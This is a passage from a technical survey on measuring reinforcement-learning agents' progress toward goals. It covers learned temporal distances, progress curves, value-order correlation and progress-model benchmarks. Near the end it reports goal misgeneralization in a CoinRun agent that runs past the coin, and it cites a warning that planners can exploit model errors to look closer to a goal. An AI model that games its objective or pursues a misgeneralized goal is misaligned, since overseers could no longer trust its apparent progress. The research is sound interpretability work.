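With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a window of 100 steps, the threshold is about 1.0. An unreached goal at distance 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.6, while one at 1.3 incurs none, because we know only that it is at least 100 steps away. For goals from other episodes, even this is an assumption, and some may be closer.

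To test the distances, Bohlinger and Peters started a simulated four-legged robot from every free cell of a maze and recorded how many steps it needed to reach the goal. In their hardest maze, the rank correlation between the learned distance and the remaining steps was 0.93. It was negative without the two penalties, and distances learned without the time loss alone were unrelated to the steps. In another maze, the goal is behind a wall, as with the dead end and the exit here. The correlation there was still 0.62 after removing the influence of straight-line distance, while distances learned without the separation loss tracked straight-line distance instead.

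The order of ChronoSRL's distances is much more reliable than their scale. The separation loss stretches the distances, so converting them into steps gives a number several times too high. A progress curve from ChronoSRL can show that the robot is getting closer to the goal, but not how many steps remain.

The distance also ignores failure, because the time loss uses only successful attempts. Bohlinger and Peters give the example of two actions that each take 200 steps to reach the goal when they succeed, but one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. Both have a target distance of 0.20. This matters for control. In the hardest maze, agents that followed only the distance spent an average of 70 out of 1,000 steps at the goal during training, compared with 682 for the full method.

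The full method therefore has another output, which predicts the probability of arriving at each future step and also learns from failed attempts. The waiting time computed from it had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the time the robot took. Someone inspecting a ChronoSRL agent can read out both. With the full method, agents reached the goal in 98% to 99% of episodes in four robot mazes, compared with 34% to 92% for three earlier methods.

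Recorded play has to include progress toward the kind of goal being measured. ChronoSRL did poorly on tasks where a robot arm had to push an object. The object rarely moved, so only 3% to 4% of the training examples had a goal that had not yet been reached but later was. A game in which the agent rarely picks up the key would have the same problem.

#### Time-to-Goal

Yu and Ye's method needs no new agent. It leaves the encoder of LeWorldModel unchanged and adds a small network $f$ on top, with 1.6% as many parameters as the whole model. The new distance between two encoded states is $d(a, b) = \alpha \lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert$, where $\alpha$ is a learned scale. From each recorded clip they draw three states: an anchor, a near state some steps later and a far state later still. The loss is

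$$\mathcal L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + d(\text{anchor}, \text{near}) - d(\text{anchor}, \text{far})\big)$$

If the near state has a distance of 2.0 and the far state 2.4, the loss is 0.6, and training pushes the two apart. If the far state has a distance of 3.5, the loss is zero. The network learns only which state comes first, so the result is a relative score, not a number of steps.

With the new distance, the planner's average success rate across four environments rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. The success rate rose from 18.0% to 58.7% in AntMaze and from 40.7% to 78.7% in FourRoom. Nothing else about the model changed, so the improvement in these two environments comes from the measure alone. In one of the other two, the planner's horizon also differed. The figures come from 50 tasks per environment and three random seeds.

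Among states about 100 steps from the goal, Time-to-Goal ranked the nearer state first in 68% of comparisons in AntMaze and 62% in FourRoom, versus 53% and 50% for Euclidean distance. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the recorded runs came from a planner that used Time-to-Goal to help choose its routes. Even so, about one comparison in three was wrong, so a single step of a progress curve means little at this range, and the trend over many steps is more informative.

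Such curves may not show progress while an agent is preparing to reach the goal, for example by fetching the key in a maze. In a task where a robot arm grasps a cube, the success rate was 63.3% when the planner scored only the final predicted state, but 4.0% when it averaged the distance over the whole predicted route. Yu and Ye attribute this to the arm having to move into position first, through states that the measure may still rate as far from the goal.

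### Why a symmetric distance fails at the ledge

Time-to-Goal gives the same distance from $a$ to $b$ as from $b$ to $a$, as does every Euclidean distance or cosine similarity within one embedding. Its training depends on this symmetry, because the loss fixes a starting state and compares two later ones, while the planner fixes a goal and compares two states that might lead to it. Swapping the start and the goal in this way is harmless if every move can be undone in the same time.

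At the ledge it is not. Write $T$ for the top of the ledge, $F$ for its foot and $S$ for the foot of the stairs, and let each be the goal in turn:

- With $F$ as the goal, $T$ is 1 step away and $S$ is 2, so a correct measure has $d(T,F) < d(S,F)$.
- With $S$ as the goal, $F$ is 2 steps away and $T$ is 3, so $d(F,S) < d(T,S)$.
- With $T$ as the goal, $S$ is 3 steps away and $F$ is 5, so $d(S,T) < d(F,T)$.

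If direction makes no difference, these combine into

$$d(T,F) < d(F,S) < d(S,T) < d(T,F)$$

which is impossible. Any symmetric measure must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong, however much play it has learned from.

The error can also distort distances to the exit. Suppose that a Euclidean measure, trained on many recorded drops, places $T$ and $F$ 1 step apart and correctly places $T$ 2 steps from the exit. Then it can place $F$ at most 1 + 2 = 3 steps from the exit, because no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. The true distance is 7. The measure therefore ranks the foot of the ledge as closer to the exit than the head of the stairs, which is 4 steps away, and falling off the ledge appears to set the agent back by at most 1 step.

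A measure fitted separately for each goal, like the bisimulation distance, avoids this problem because it doesn't need to be consistent across the three comparisons. ChronoSRL avoids it by encoding states and goals with different networks, so the distance from $T$ to $F$ and the distance from $F$ to $T$ involve four different vectors. However, its distances are not constrained to be consistent along a route.

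### One-way distances from contrastive learning

Contrastive learning estimates reachability by training a network to identify which of several candidate goals the agent reached from a given state. One candidate is a state the agent visited later in the same episode, and the others are drawn at random from other episodes. The network scores every candidate, and training raises the score of the true goal relative to the rest. True goals are usually close to the given state, because the probability of drawing a later state is multiplied by $\gamma < 1$ for each additional step.

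To win this game, a network has to weigh how often a candidate follows the given state against how common it is in general. With enough data, the best possible score is

$$f(s, g) = \ln \frac{p(g \mid s)}{p(g)} + \text{constant}$$

where $p(g \mid s)$ is the probability of drawing $g$ as a later state of $s$, and $p(g)$ is its share among all the goals drawn. Suppose the exit makes up 10% of all goals. If it is the later state in 30% of draws from the head of the stairs, the score there is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If it is the later state in 15% of draws from the dead end, the score there is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

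This score ranks states correctly for one goal, but it is not yet a distance. A goal state the agent visits often gets lower scores than a rare one that is equally easy to reach, so scores for different goals are not comparable. A state's score with itself also varies from state to state, whereas the distance from a state to itself should always be zero.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, solve both problems with a subtraction:

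$$d(s, g) = f(g, g) - f(s, g) = \ln \frac{p(g \mid g)}{p(g \mid s)}$$

The share $p(g)$ cancels, and the distance from the goal to itself is zero. If the exit is the later state in 60% of draws that start at the exit, the distance to the exit is ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.69 from the head of the stairs and ln(0.60/0.15) ≈ 1.39 from the dead end.

They show that this distance has a direct meaning in steps. If $H$ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches $g$ from $s$, then

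$$d(s, g) = -\ln \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H}\big]$$

When the agent always needs exactly $\tau$ steps, this distance is $-\tau \ln \gamma$, the same unit that ChronoSRL uses. The two measures differ when the agent sometimes fails. For example, the two actions can both reach a goal in 200 steps, one in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. If $\gamma = 0.999$ and a failed attempt never reaches the goal, ChronoSRL's target is 0.20 for both actions, while the distance of Myers and colleagues is 0.31 for the reliable action and 2.50 for the unreliable one.

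#### The triangle inequality without symmetry

A useful distance should satisfy $d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$ for any waypoint $w$, since an agent that can get from $s$ to $w$ and from $w$ to $g$ can also get from $s$ to $g$. Earlier definitions of temporal distance lost this property in games with chance events. Here it holds. Passing through $w$ is only one of the ways to reach $g$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H(s,g)}\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H(s,w)}\big] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H(w,g)}\big]$$

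and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the inequality.

Building the triangle inequality into the network helps most when no recorded episode covers the whole route. If one episode goes from the bottom of the ledge to the top of the stairs in 3 steps, and another goes from there to the exit in 4, the bottom of the ledge is at most 7 steps from the exit. A network that satisfies the inequality by design has to keep its estimate within this limit.

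The definition allows the distance between two states to differ by direction. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance from the top of the ledge to its foot is 0.11, and the distance back is 0.53, which correspond to 1 step and 5 steps. The four cells are 0.21, 0.42, 0.74 and 0.95 from the exit, which is the correct order. If the maze had no stairs, the distance from the foot to the top would be infinite, a limitation that Myers and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, a trained network will output a large number, and the inspector can't tell from it whether the climb is impossible or just missing from the recorded play.

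An ordinary Euclidean embedding cannot store such distances, so Myers and colleagues use a network whose output has a one-way part and a symmetric part:

$$d(x, y) = \max_i \big[\max(0,\; h_i(x) - h_i(y))\big] + \lVert e(x) - e(y) \rVert$$

Here $h$ and $e$ are learned embeddings. For the ledge, each needs only one number per cell. If $e$ differs by 1 between the top and the foot, and $h$ is 4 higher at the foot, the distance down is 0 + 1 = 1 and the distance back up is 4 + 1 = 5. One version of the method trains this network directly in the guessing game. Another starts from a trained contrastive network and transfers its distances, which suits an inspector whose agent already contains one.

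Myers and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional plane with four kinds of recorded routes, each running in one direction only. Getting from some places to others required joining pieces of different routes. Agents that followed the new distance reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. On recorded data from a robot maze, the method clearly improved results in the largest layouts, with a success rate of 74.5% against 54.1% for the same contrastive learning without the triangle inequality. In one medium layout, it practically tied with an older one-way distance, at 78.0% against 76.5%. The experiments used small networks, and the proofs assume that the game has separate, countable states.

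### Which measure to use

The choice depends mostly on what the inspector has. If several rows of the table apply, exact step counts are the best option and recorded play is the next best. A picture of the goal is enough to use a distance learned from play, because the network can encode the picture like any other state.

| Available | Measure | Dead end behind the wall | Ledge | Check before use |
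|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a picture of the goal | Embedding distance, or straight-line distance in open terrain | Often ranked too near | Wrong in at least one direction | Does the distance still fall when the goal is far away? |
| The rules of the game | Backward search | Correct | Correct | Are there few enough states to search? |
| Recorded play | One-way contrastive distance or ChronoSRL, or Time-to-Goal if every move can be undone | Correct if the play includes the detour | Correct for the first two if the play includes both directions, wrong for Time-to-Goal | How often does the play reach goals of this kind? |
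| A goal in words | A vision-language model that compares pairs of frames | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | How many pairs with a known order does it get right? |

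## Reading progress from goal similarity over an episode

A progress curve shows how close the agent is to its goal at each step of an episode. Episodes start at different distances from the goal, so it helps to put their curves on a common scale:

$$p_t = 1 - \frac{d(s_t, g)}{d(s_0, g)}$$

Here $d(s_t, g)$ is the current distance to the goal and $d(s_0, g)$ is the distance at the start. The curve begins at 0 and reaches 1 at the goal. An agent that starts 40 steps from the exit has progress 0.75 when it is 10 steps away, and −0.25 if it strays to 50 steps away. The plot should keep the negative values because they show that the agent is farther from the goal than at the start.

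For a similarity score, progress is the rise since the start divided by the largest possible rise. If the cosine similarity starts at 0.6 and is now 0.96, progress is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. This calculation requires a known score for the finished task, which is missing when the goal is a sentence. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales each episode so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The rescaled score always reaches 1, even if the agent only got from 40 steps away to 38 and then stopped. *TOPReward* uses it only to view progress within an episode, and compares episodes by their raw scores.

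The common scale also doesn't show distance in steps. A rise of 0.1 is 4 steps in one level and 20 in another, so a published curve should include the starting distance.

### Progress and loss over k steps

To find out where an agent loses time, an inspector can measure progress over a short stretch. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, define progress over $k$ steps as the fall in distance. The loss is the number of steps taken minus that progress:

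$$P = d(s_t, g) - d(s_{t+k}, g), \qquad L = k - P$$

If the distance falls from 40 to 37 in 5 steps, progress is 3 and the loss is 2. If the distance is the exact shortest distance to the goal, the earliest the agent can finish is now 2 steps later than before.

Losses add up over an episode. In this invented run through the maze with the key and the door, the exit is 40 steps away by the shortest route and the agent takes 50:

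| Steps | What the agent does | Shortest distance afterwards | Loss | Progress by shortest distance | Progress by straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Fetches the key | 30 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.40 |
| 10–20 | Circles the room | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | −0.40 |
| 20–35 | Opens the door | 15 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 35–50 | Walks to the exit | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total loss equals the 10 extra steps, and the table shows that the agent spent all of them circling the room.

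#### Why the distance cannot fall faster than the agent moves

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result. There, an exact shortest distance can't fall by more than $k$ in $k$ steps:

$$d(s_t, g) \;\le\; d(s_t, s_{t+k}) + d(s_{t+k}, g) \;\le\; k + d(s_{t+k}, g)$$

The first inequality is the triangle inequality. The second holds because the agent travelled from $s_t$ to $s_{t+k}$ in $k$ steps, so the shortest route between them takes at most $k$ steps. Progress is therefore at most $k$, and the loss is never negative. If a measure falls from 40 to 31 in 5 steps, at least one of the two distances is wrong, and their errors total at least 4 steps.

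The rule applies only to distances measured in steps, not to relative scores such as the one from Time-to-Goal. Chance events can also break the rule. If a door has a 5% chance of opening at each step, the average wait is 20 steps, so the expected distance drops by about 20 steps when the door opens.

Some measures estimate how many steps this particular agent will take to reach the goal, including its usual detours. If the game is deterministic and the agent always acts the same way, that number falls by exactly 1 at every step, even while the agent circles the room. The loss is then always zero, so only a measure of the shortest distance can reveal wasted steps.

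#### How noisy a learned distance is

Yuan and colleagues learn a one-way distance from recorded play. Their network satisfies the triangle inequality by design, but it has to learn that states $k$ steps apart are at most $k$ apart, and it does so only approximately. They tested it on 20,000 pairs of states per task, with each pair 1 to 100 steps apart in the recording:

| Task | Average error for pairs 1–8 steps apart | Rank correlation with recorded steps | Single steps that show progress |
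|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block into place) | 1.55 steps | 0.85 | 81% |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 1.51 steps | 0.80 | 66% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 1.62 steps | 0.51 | 59% |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.74 steps | 0.22 | 72% |

In three of the tasks, the typical error is larger than a single step, so the loss over one step means little. The same error would matter much less over 20 steps. The results for Cube show that a measure can register most single steps correctly and still order distant states poorly. The recordings may partly explain this because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, recorded time is not the shortest possible time.

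They call the negative of the loss the temporal advantage and use it to train agents that imitate recorded play. Each recorded action with loss $L$ gets a weight of $e^{-L}$, capped at 20, so an action with a loss of 2 counts 0.14 times as much as one with no loss. The success rate rose from 68% to 100% in Reacher and from 75% to 84% in PushT when the agents were trained with this weighting and given the learned representation as an extra input. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but it suggests that the distance carries useful information despite the noise.

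### What the shapes mean

A steady rise in goal similarity over an episode is weak evidence that the measure tracks progress, because a measure that tracks only elapsed time would also rise steadily.

A plateau can mean that the agent is stuck, that it is waiting for something, or that the measure has stopped responding, as Euclidean distances between embeddings do far from the goal. The inspector can tell these cases apart by moving the agent a few steps nearer to the goal by hand and checking whether the score changes. A measure based on the agent's position stays flat while the agent waits for a lift, but an exact distance keeps falling because the lift's position is part of the state.

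Fetching the key is a necessary detour. In the table above, it counts as progress by shortest distance, but the straight-line curve drops to −0.40. One remedy is to measure progress along a demonstration that includes the detour. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, record which steps of a demonstration an agent's states match, and treat the furthest step matched often enough as the limit of the agent's current ability. An inspector could plot the furthest step matched so far in an episode, but that curve never falls, so it hides setbacks. It can also jump ahead if the agent passes a place that the demonstration visits only later.

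An agent that goes in loops produces a curve that rises and falls with little net change. A simple measure of this is the net change divided by the total movement up and down. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio as part of its stability score. If the distance to the goal runs 40, 30, 35, 20, 10, 0, the net change is 40 and the total movement is 50, giving 0.8. Pure loops give 0. Long flat stretches don't lower the ratio, so *RoboValue* also multiplies it by the share of time in which the curve changes.

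The meaning of a sudden jump depends on its direction. An exact distance can rise by any amount in one step. At the ledge in the earlier maze, falling off takes the agent from 2 steps away to 7, a loss of 6. A sudden fall in distance points to a chance event or an error. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports such an error in a simulated online shop, where an agent's estimate of its own progress went from 0% to 100% when it mistook a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt it was meant to buy.

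Jumps are normal for measures that count stages instead of steps. In *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026), the curves for household tasks rise sharply at key steps and stay flat during irrelevant ones.

Goal similarity is most misleading when the agent reaches a dead end that looks close to the goal. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Suppose the only box starts 8 squares from its target and the agent pushes it into a corner next to the target. Counting squares gives a progress of 1 − 1/8 ≈ 0.88, so the curve looks like that of an agent that has nearly finished, although the puzzle can no longer be solved. A backward search from the solved puzzle reveals the error because it never reaches this state.

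Goal-similarity curves are especially likely to mislead when the agent plans by minimizing its distance to the goal. Zhang, Chandra and da Silva (2026) warn in *What Should World Models Plan Over?* that a planner can lower its predicted cost by exploiting errors in its model of the game, without making real progress. It is therefore safer to draw the curve with a measure the agent did not use for planning or training.

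### Checking the curve against time

The most common check uses successful episodes by skilled players, in which progress should mostly increase with time. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced value-order correlation (VOC) for this purpose. VOC is the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, and ranges from −1 to 1.

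Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), gives a vision-language model 30 frames from a video of a robot and asks how complete the task is in each. When the frames were in order, the model produced steadily rising percentages whether the robot succeeded or not. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled all the frames except the first, which served as a reference point. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average VOC was 0.74 on RT-1 and 0.51 on Bridge, two large sets of demonstrations. On 250 harder tasks for two-armed robots, the median was 0.12, which rose to 0.37 when the model also received one solved example.

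A low VOC can mean a poor measure or a poor episode. Ma and colleagues mostly blame the episodes and suggest using VOC to find bad data. Their explanation fits the DROID dataset, which scored −0.01 and has many badly placed cameras. It fits RoboNet less well, because that dataset contains a lot of aimless movement, which should give a VOC near 0. RoboNet scored −0.85, so the estimates must have fallen consistently over time.

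TOPReward gives a model the video up to a given moment and a statement that the robot completes the task, then measures progress by the probability the model assigns to "True" instead of asking for a percentage. On 33 robot datasets, this gave a VOC of 0.87 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.22 for GVL with the same model. On a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, the figures were 0.94 and 0.32. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, GVL did better, at 0.57 against 0.43.

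The videos given to TOPReward get longer as the episode goes on, so a high VOC could partly reflect their length. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing 150 successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average log-probability fell from −1.68 to −5.04, corresponding to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The score therefore depends on the instruction, but this test doesn't show whether the score falls when the robot undoes its work.

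#### Failed episodes and setbacks

A stopwatch has a perfect VOC because its reading always increases with time. If the distances to the goal are 40, 30, 35, 20, 10 and 0, an exact measure of progress has a VOC of 0.94, because it correctly falls when the distance rises from 30 to 35. We therefore can't use VOC on successful episodes to distinguish a good measure from a stopwatch, and the stopwatch can even score higher.

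*ProgressFlip* (2026) compares several progress models on robot tasks that include failures. Three of them, RECAP, TimeRewarder and STEAM, had VOCs above 0.97 in simulation, but their AUCs for detecting failures were between 0.52 and 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50. The paper's own model, which learns from moments when a human had to intervene, reached an AUC of 0.65 with an equally high VOC. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also finds that when the state of the task and elapsed time diverge, most of the models it evaluates follow elapsed time.

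Failed episodes are therefore an essential second check, but VOC need not be low on all of them, since an agent can make real progress and still run out of time. Failures are most useful if the inspector knows when the agent went wrong. Liu and colleagues recorded sets of episodes that begin with the same error, which the robot then ignores, repairs, or tries and fails to repair. A good score should fall during the error, rise during the attempted repair, and keep rising only if the repair works. An inspector can build similar episodes in a game by making the agent drop the key.

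Their leaderboard includes some of the newest general models:

| Model | Tracking progress | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.0 | 12.8 |
| Flora | 81.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.9 | −2.2 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.5 | −10.8 |

The two columns combine different tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The recovery test is also strict, because every stage has to move in the right direction. Even so, Liu and colleagues conclude that models with good progress estimates struggle to recognise a successful recovery.

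Specialised models also do worse when there are setbacks. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) presents NimCritic, whose main progress score was 0.88 on expert runs of familiar tasks and 0.66 on runs with at least one setback. Its overall score was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.73 for GVL with GPT-6-Sol.

#### Reversed episodes

Playing an episode backwards separates progress from elapsed time, since the score should now fall. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the correlation for the normal and the reversed video and combines them as

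$$\text{VOC-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{VOC} \cdot \text{VROC}}{\text{VOC} + \text{VROC}}$$

where VROC measures agreement with the reversed order. A model with 0.9 forwards and 0.1 backwards gets only 0.18. Liu and colleagues play each video forwards and then backwards in one piece, so that a model with memory has to notice the turning point.

The test is informative only for measures that use several frames, because a distance that scores each state separately gives the same numbers in either direction and always passes. For models that compare two frames, a simpler version is to swap the frames and check whether the model still picks the same one. *EgoTSR++* (2026) reports that current vision-language models can fail this test.

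Reversed videos are also a poor substitute for real mistakes. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, note that reversed videos can show physically impossible events, such as an agent floating up a ledge. The researchers instead marked the errors in 3,156 robot episodes by hand and built a reference curve that falls during each error and rises afterwards. Correlating a measure with this curve, instead of with time, gives it a higher score if it registers setbacks.

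#### Comparison with true distances

The true shortest distance to the goal is the best reference for goal similarity when the game allows a backward search. The comparison should include states away from the usual route, especially dead ends, because a similarity curve that is correct along the route can be badly wrong off it.

An evaluation of progress estimates should also cover both the order and the size of the distances. *ProgressCompass* (2026) points out that a model can get the order right and the values wrong, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues found a mild case of this when their model, REMORA, tracked a robot's progress in storing medicine bottles. REMORA had a slightly smaller average error than an earlier model, SARM (3.3 percentage points against 3.5), but a lower rank correlation with the reference (0.96 against 0.98).

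### Comparing the curve with the agent's value estimate

The agent's value estimate can also be converted into a number of remaining steps. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and the agent needs $n$ more steps, the value is $\gamma^n$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln V}{\ln \gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.6 corresponds to −0.511/−0.01005, or about 51 steps from the goal. The conversion is less precise far from the goal. An error of 0.01 changes the result by less than 2 steps at a value of 0.6, but by about 20 steps at 0.05.

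The formula assumes the agent always succeeds. A value of 0.6 also fits an agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps but only 70% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.60. The correct formula also depends on the reward. In Door Key, an agent that reaches the goal at step 40 of 100 earns 0.64, so its value at step 20 is $0.64 \times 0.99^{20} = 0.52$. The simple formula would convert this value to 64 remaining steps instead of 20.

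Suppose the exact distance to the exit is 20 steps, so that the value can be at most $0.99^{20} = 0.82$. If the agent's estimate is 0.6, the inspector can let it play on from this state 100 times:

- If it always arrives after about 51 steps, the estimate is right and the agent takes a long route.
- If it arrives after 20 steps in 73% of the runs and fails in the rest, the estimate is also right, and the problem is the risk of failure.
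- If it always arrives after 20 steps, the estimate is too low.

An estimate of 0.9 would correspond to 10 steps, which is impossible here. Either the agent's estimate is too high, or it includes a reward other than the one at the exit.

If the distance stays flat while the value keeps rising, the agent may be on a detour it usually takes, since each step still brings it closer to its expected arrival. If the Sokoban curve stays at 0.88 while the value drops toward 0, the value estimate probably reflects a dead end that the distance does not. If both the curve and the value stay high, only a search or further play can reveal the dead end.

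### A Minecraft agent that predicts its remaining steps

*Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that predicts how many more steps it needs to reach its goal and uses the prediction to choose its actions. The agent learned by imitating successful episodes that VPT had played. In a finished recording, the number of remaining steps, called the horizon, is known for every frame.

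The agent predicts its horizon, the number of steps left to reach the goal, by choosing among 16 ranges: ten of 10 steps each up to 100, five of 20 steps each up to 200, and one for everything beyond. Predicting the exact number would be infeasible because it depends heavily on whether a tree or an animal is nearby. During training, the policy receives the true horizon. During play, it receives the predicted horizon minus a small constant, which Cai and colleagues believe encourages the agent to finish sooner. Subtracting too much made the agent perform worse.

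On four tasks set in grassy plains, such as collecting wood and hunting sheep, the agent succeeded in 55% of episodes, compared with 35% without horizon prediction. Adding a recurrent memory raised the success rate to 65%. With the memory but without horizon prediction, the success rate was 26 points lower than the original agent's, so the memory did not make up for the missing prediction.

These results show that the prediction helps the agent, but not how accurate it is. To plot a progress curve, an inspector should use the prediction before the subtraction, which lowers the number to make the agent hurry. The curve will be flat while the goal is more than 200 steps away, which can be most of an episode that lasts up to 600. Because the agent learned only from successes, it cannot predict that it will never reach the goal, so it may keep predicting 40 remaining steps after losing track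 of its sheep.

Later models address some of these problems. REMORA, the model of Wang and colleagues, predicts progress as a distribution over 201 levels and carries a visual memory from frame to frame. Its estimate is the peak of the distribution closest to its previous estimate. An average would be misleading when a frame could come from either 20% or 80% of the way through a task, because it would give 50%. On the bottle task, where about a fifth of the test episodes contained errors, using the median instead of the closest peak raised the average error from 3.3 to 6.0 percentage points. REMORA's estimate can also fall, because its training data included mistakes as well as smooth runs, though every episode in the data eventually succeeded.

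RynnValue predicts temporal distance for many robot tasks without training on each one. *ProgressFlip* reports that RynnValue's VOC was 0.80 in simulation but only 0.06 on real robots, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to a game.

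## Using both measurements to find out which goal an agent pursues

A progress curve measures an agent's approach to one chosen goal, but several goals may fit everything a reward-only agent did in training. An agent that always ends up at a coin beside a wall may be heading for the coin, heading for the wall or just moving right. Comparing attention and progress for each candidate can narrow down which goal the agent is pursuing.

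### A goal classifier that steers attention

*Goal-Aware Cross-Entropy for Multi-Target Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to combining the two measurements. Its agents train in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person game Doom. Each level contains four objects of different classes. The agents are goal-conditioned, meaning that an instruction such as "Get the Bonus" tells them which class to reach. An agent earns 10 points for reaching the right object and loses 1 for reaching a wrong one, and either one ends the episode.

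Whenever the agent succeeds, the program stores the final image together with the name of the goal. A classifier learns from this collection which goal an image belongs to, and no person has to label anything. Its loss over a batch of images is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GACE}} = -\sum_i \ln g_i(z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the goal the agent reached in image $i$ and $g_i(z_i)$ is the probability the classifier gives to that goal. An image with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{RL}} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{GACE}}$, the ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus half the classifier's. The classifier and the policy share the layers that process the image, so the policy's features also become better at telling the objects apart.

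In the full design, the classifier also steers attention. Its first layer supplies a query $q$. A recurrent layer that has already combined the image with the instruction supplies a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The network then computes

$$u = \tanh(W_q q + W_k k), \qquad h = v \odot u$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. If $v$ is (2, −1, 3) and $u$ is (0.9, 0, −0.5), the result $h$ is (1.8, 0, −1.5). The first feature passes almost unchanged, the second disappears, and the third shrinks and changes sign.

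Unlike the attention modules described so far, $u$ weights features rather than places in the image. The network has compressed the image into a list of 256 numbers before this step, so the weights can't be drawn over the screen. There is also no softmax, so the weights need not add up to 1.

The table gives average success rates, in percent, over five training runs. The agents trained on 40 wall, floor and ceiling textures, and the "new textures" columns show their results on 10 others.

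| Agent | Plain room | Room, new textures | Maze | Maze, new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without classifier | 56.6 | 4.0 | 33.5 | 4.4 |
| With classifier | 95.0 | 69.8 | 52.6 | 38.0 |
| With classifier and attention | 95.6 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 48.5 |

The classifier accounts for most of the gain in the room, while attention adds 26 points in the maze. Some of those 26 points may come from the extra layers or from the classifier's information reaching the policy directly. On a robot-arm task, Kim and colleagues passed the classifier's features to the policy without attention. The success rate was 81.5%, compared with 89.3% for the full design, but it varied by about 10 points between runs.

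#### Pictures of three agents

To see what the agents responded to in the room with new textures, Kim and colleagues made perturbation saliency maps using the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The agent without the classifier was most sensitive to the edges of the walls, and it walked up to walls instead of looking for the goal. In one frame, its saliency map highlighted the goal object on the right, but the agent turned left. The agent with the classifier responded to all the objects and to some edges. Once the goal was in view, the agent with attention responded to it and almost nothing else.

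The first picture is less informative than it looks because its agent had not learned the task. The agent succeeded in 4.0% of episodes in this setting, while random moves succeed in 6.6%. Comparing the other two agents is better because both were competent, but that comparison relies on a few frames judged by eye.

After 200,000 training updates, the classifier identified the right goal in 99.3% of goal images with familiar textures and 89.2% of those with new ones. However, its output shows which goal an image resembles, not how far away that goal is. It learned only from images of moments when an agent reached a goal. In ViZDoom, it has four outputs and no "none of these" option, so even a view of a blank wall gets four probabilities that add up to 1. A progress curve for these agents would need a separate measure of distance, such as the number of steps to each object.

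### The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

An agent in the platform game CoinRun has only a reward, 10 points for touching a coin. It starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

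This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues contrast with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. (The VPT agent that attacked a villager under leaves is harder to classify, because it may have mistaken him for a tree.)

The success rate alone can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, so it could pass for a mediocre coin-seeker. But a simple policy that always moved right, with random jumps, got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues scored their agents differently,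 so their rates are not comparable with these.

#### Two goals in one agent

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate, using 950 images from different stages of levels. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient saliency maps of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. They note that the maps don't rule out the coin having some effect. The comparison of images with and without a coin is therefore stronger evidence.

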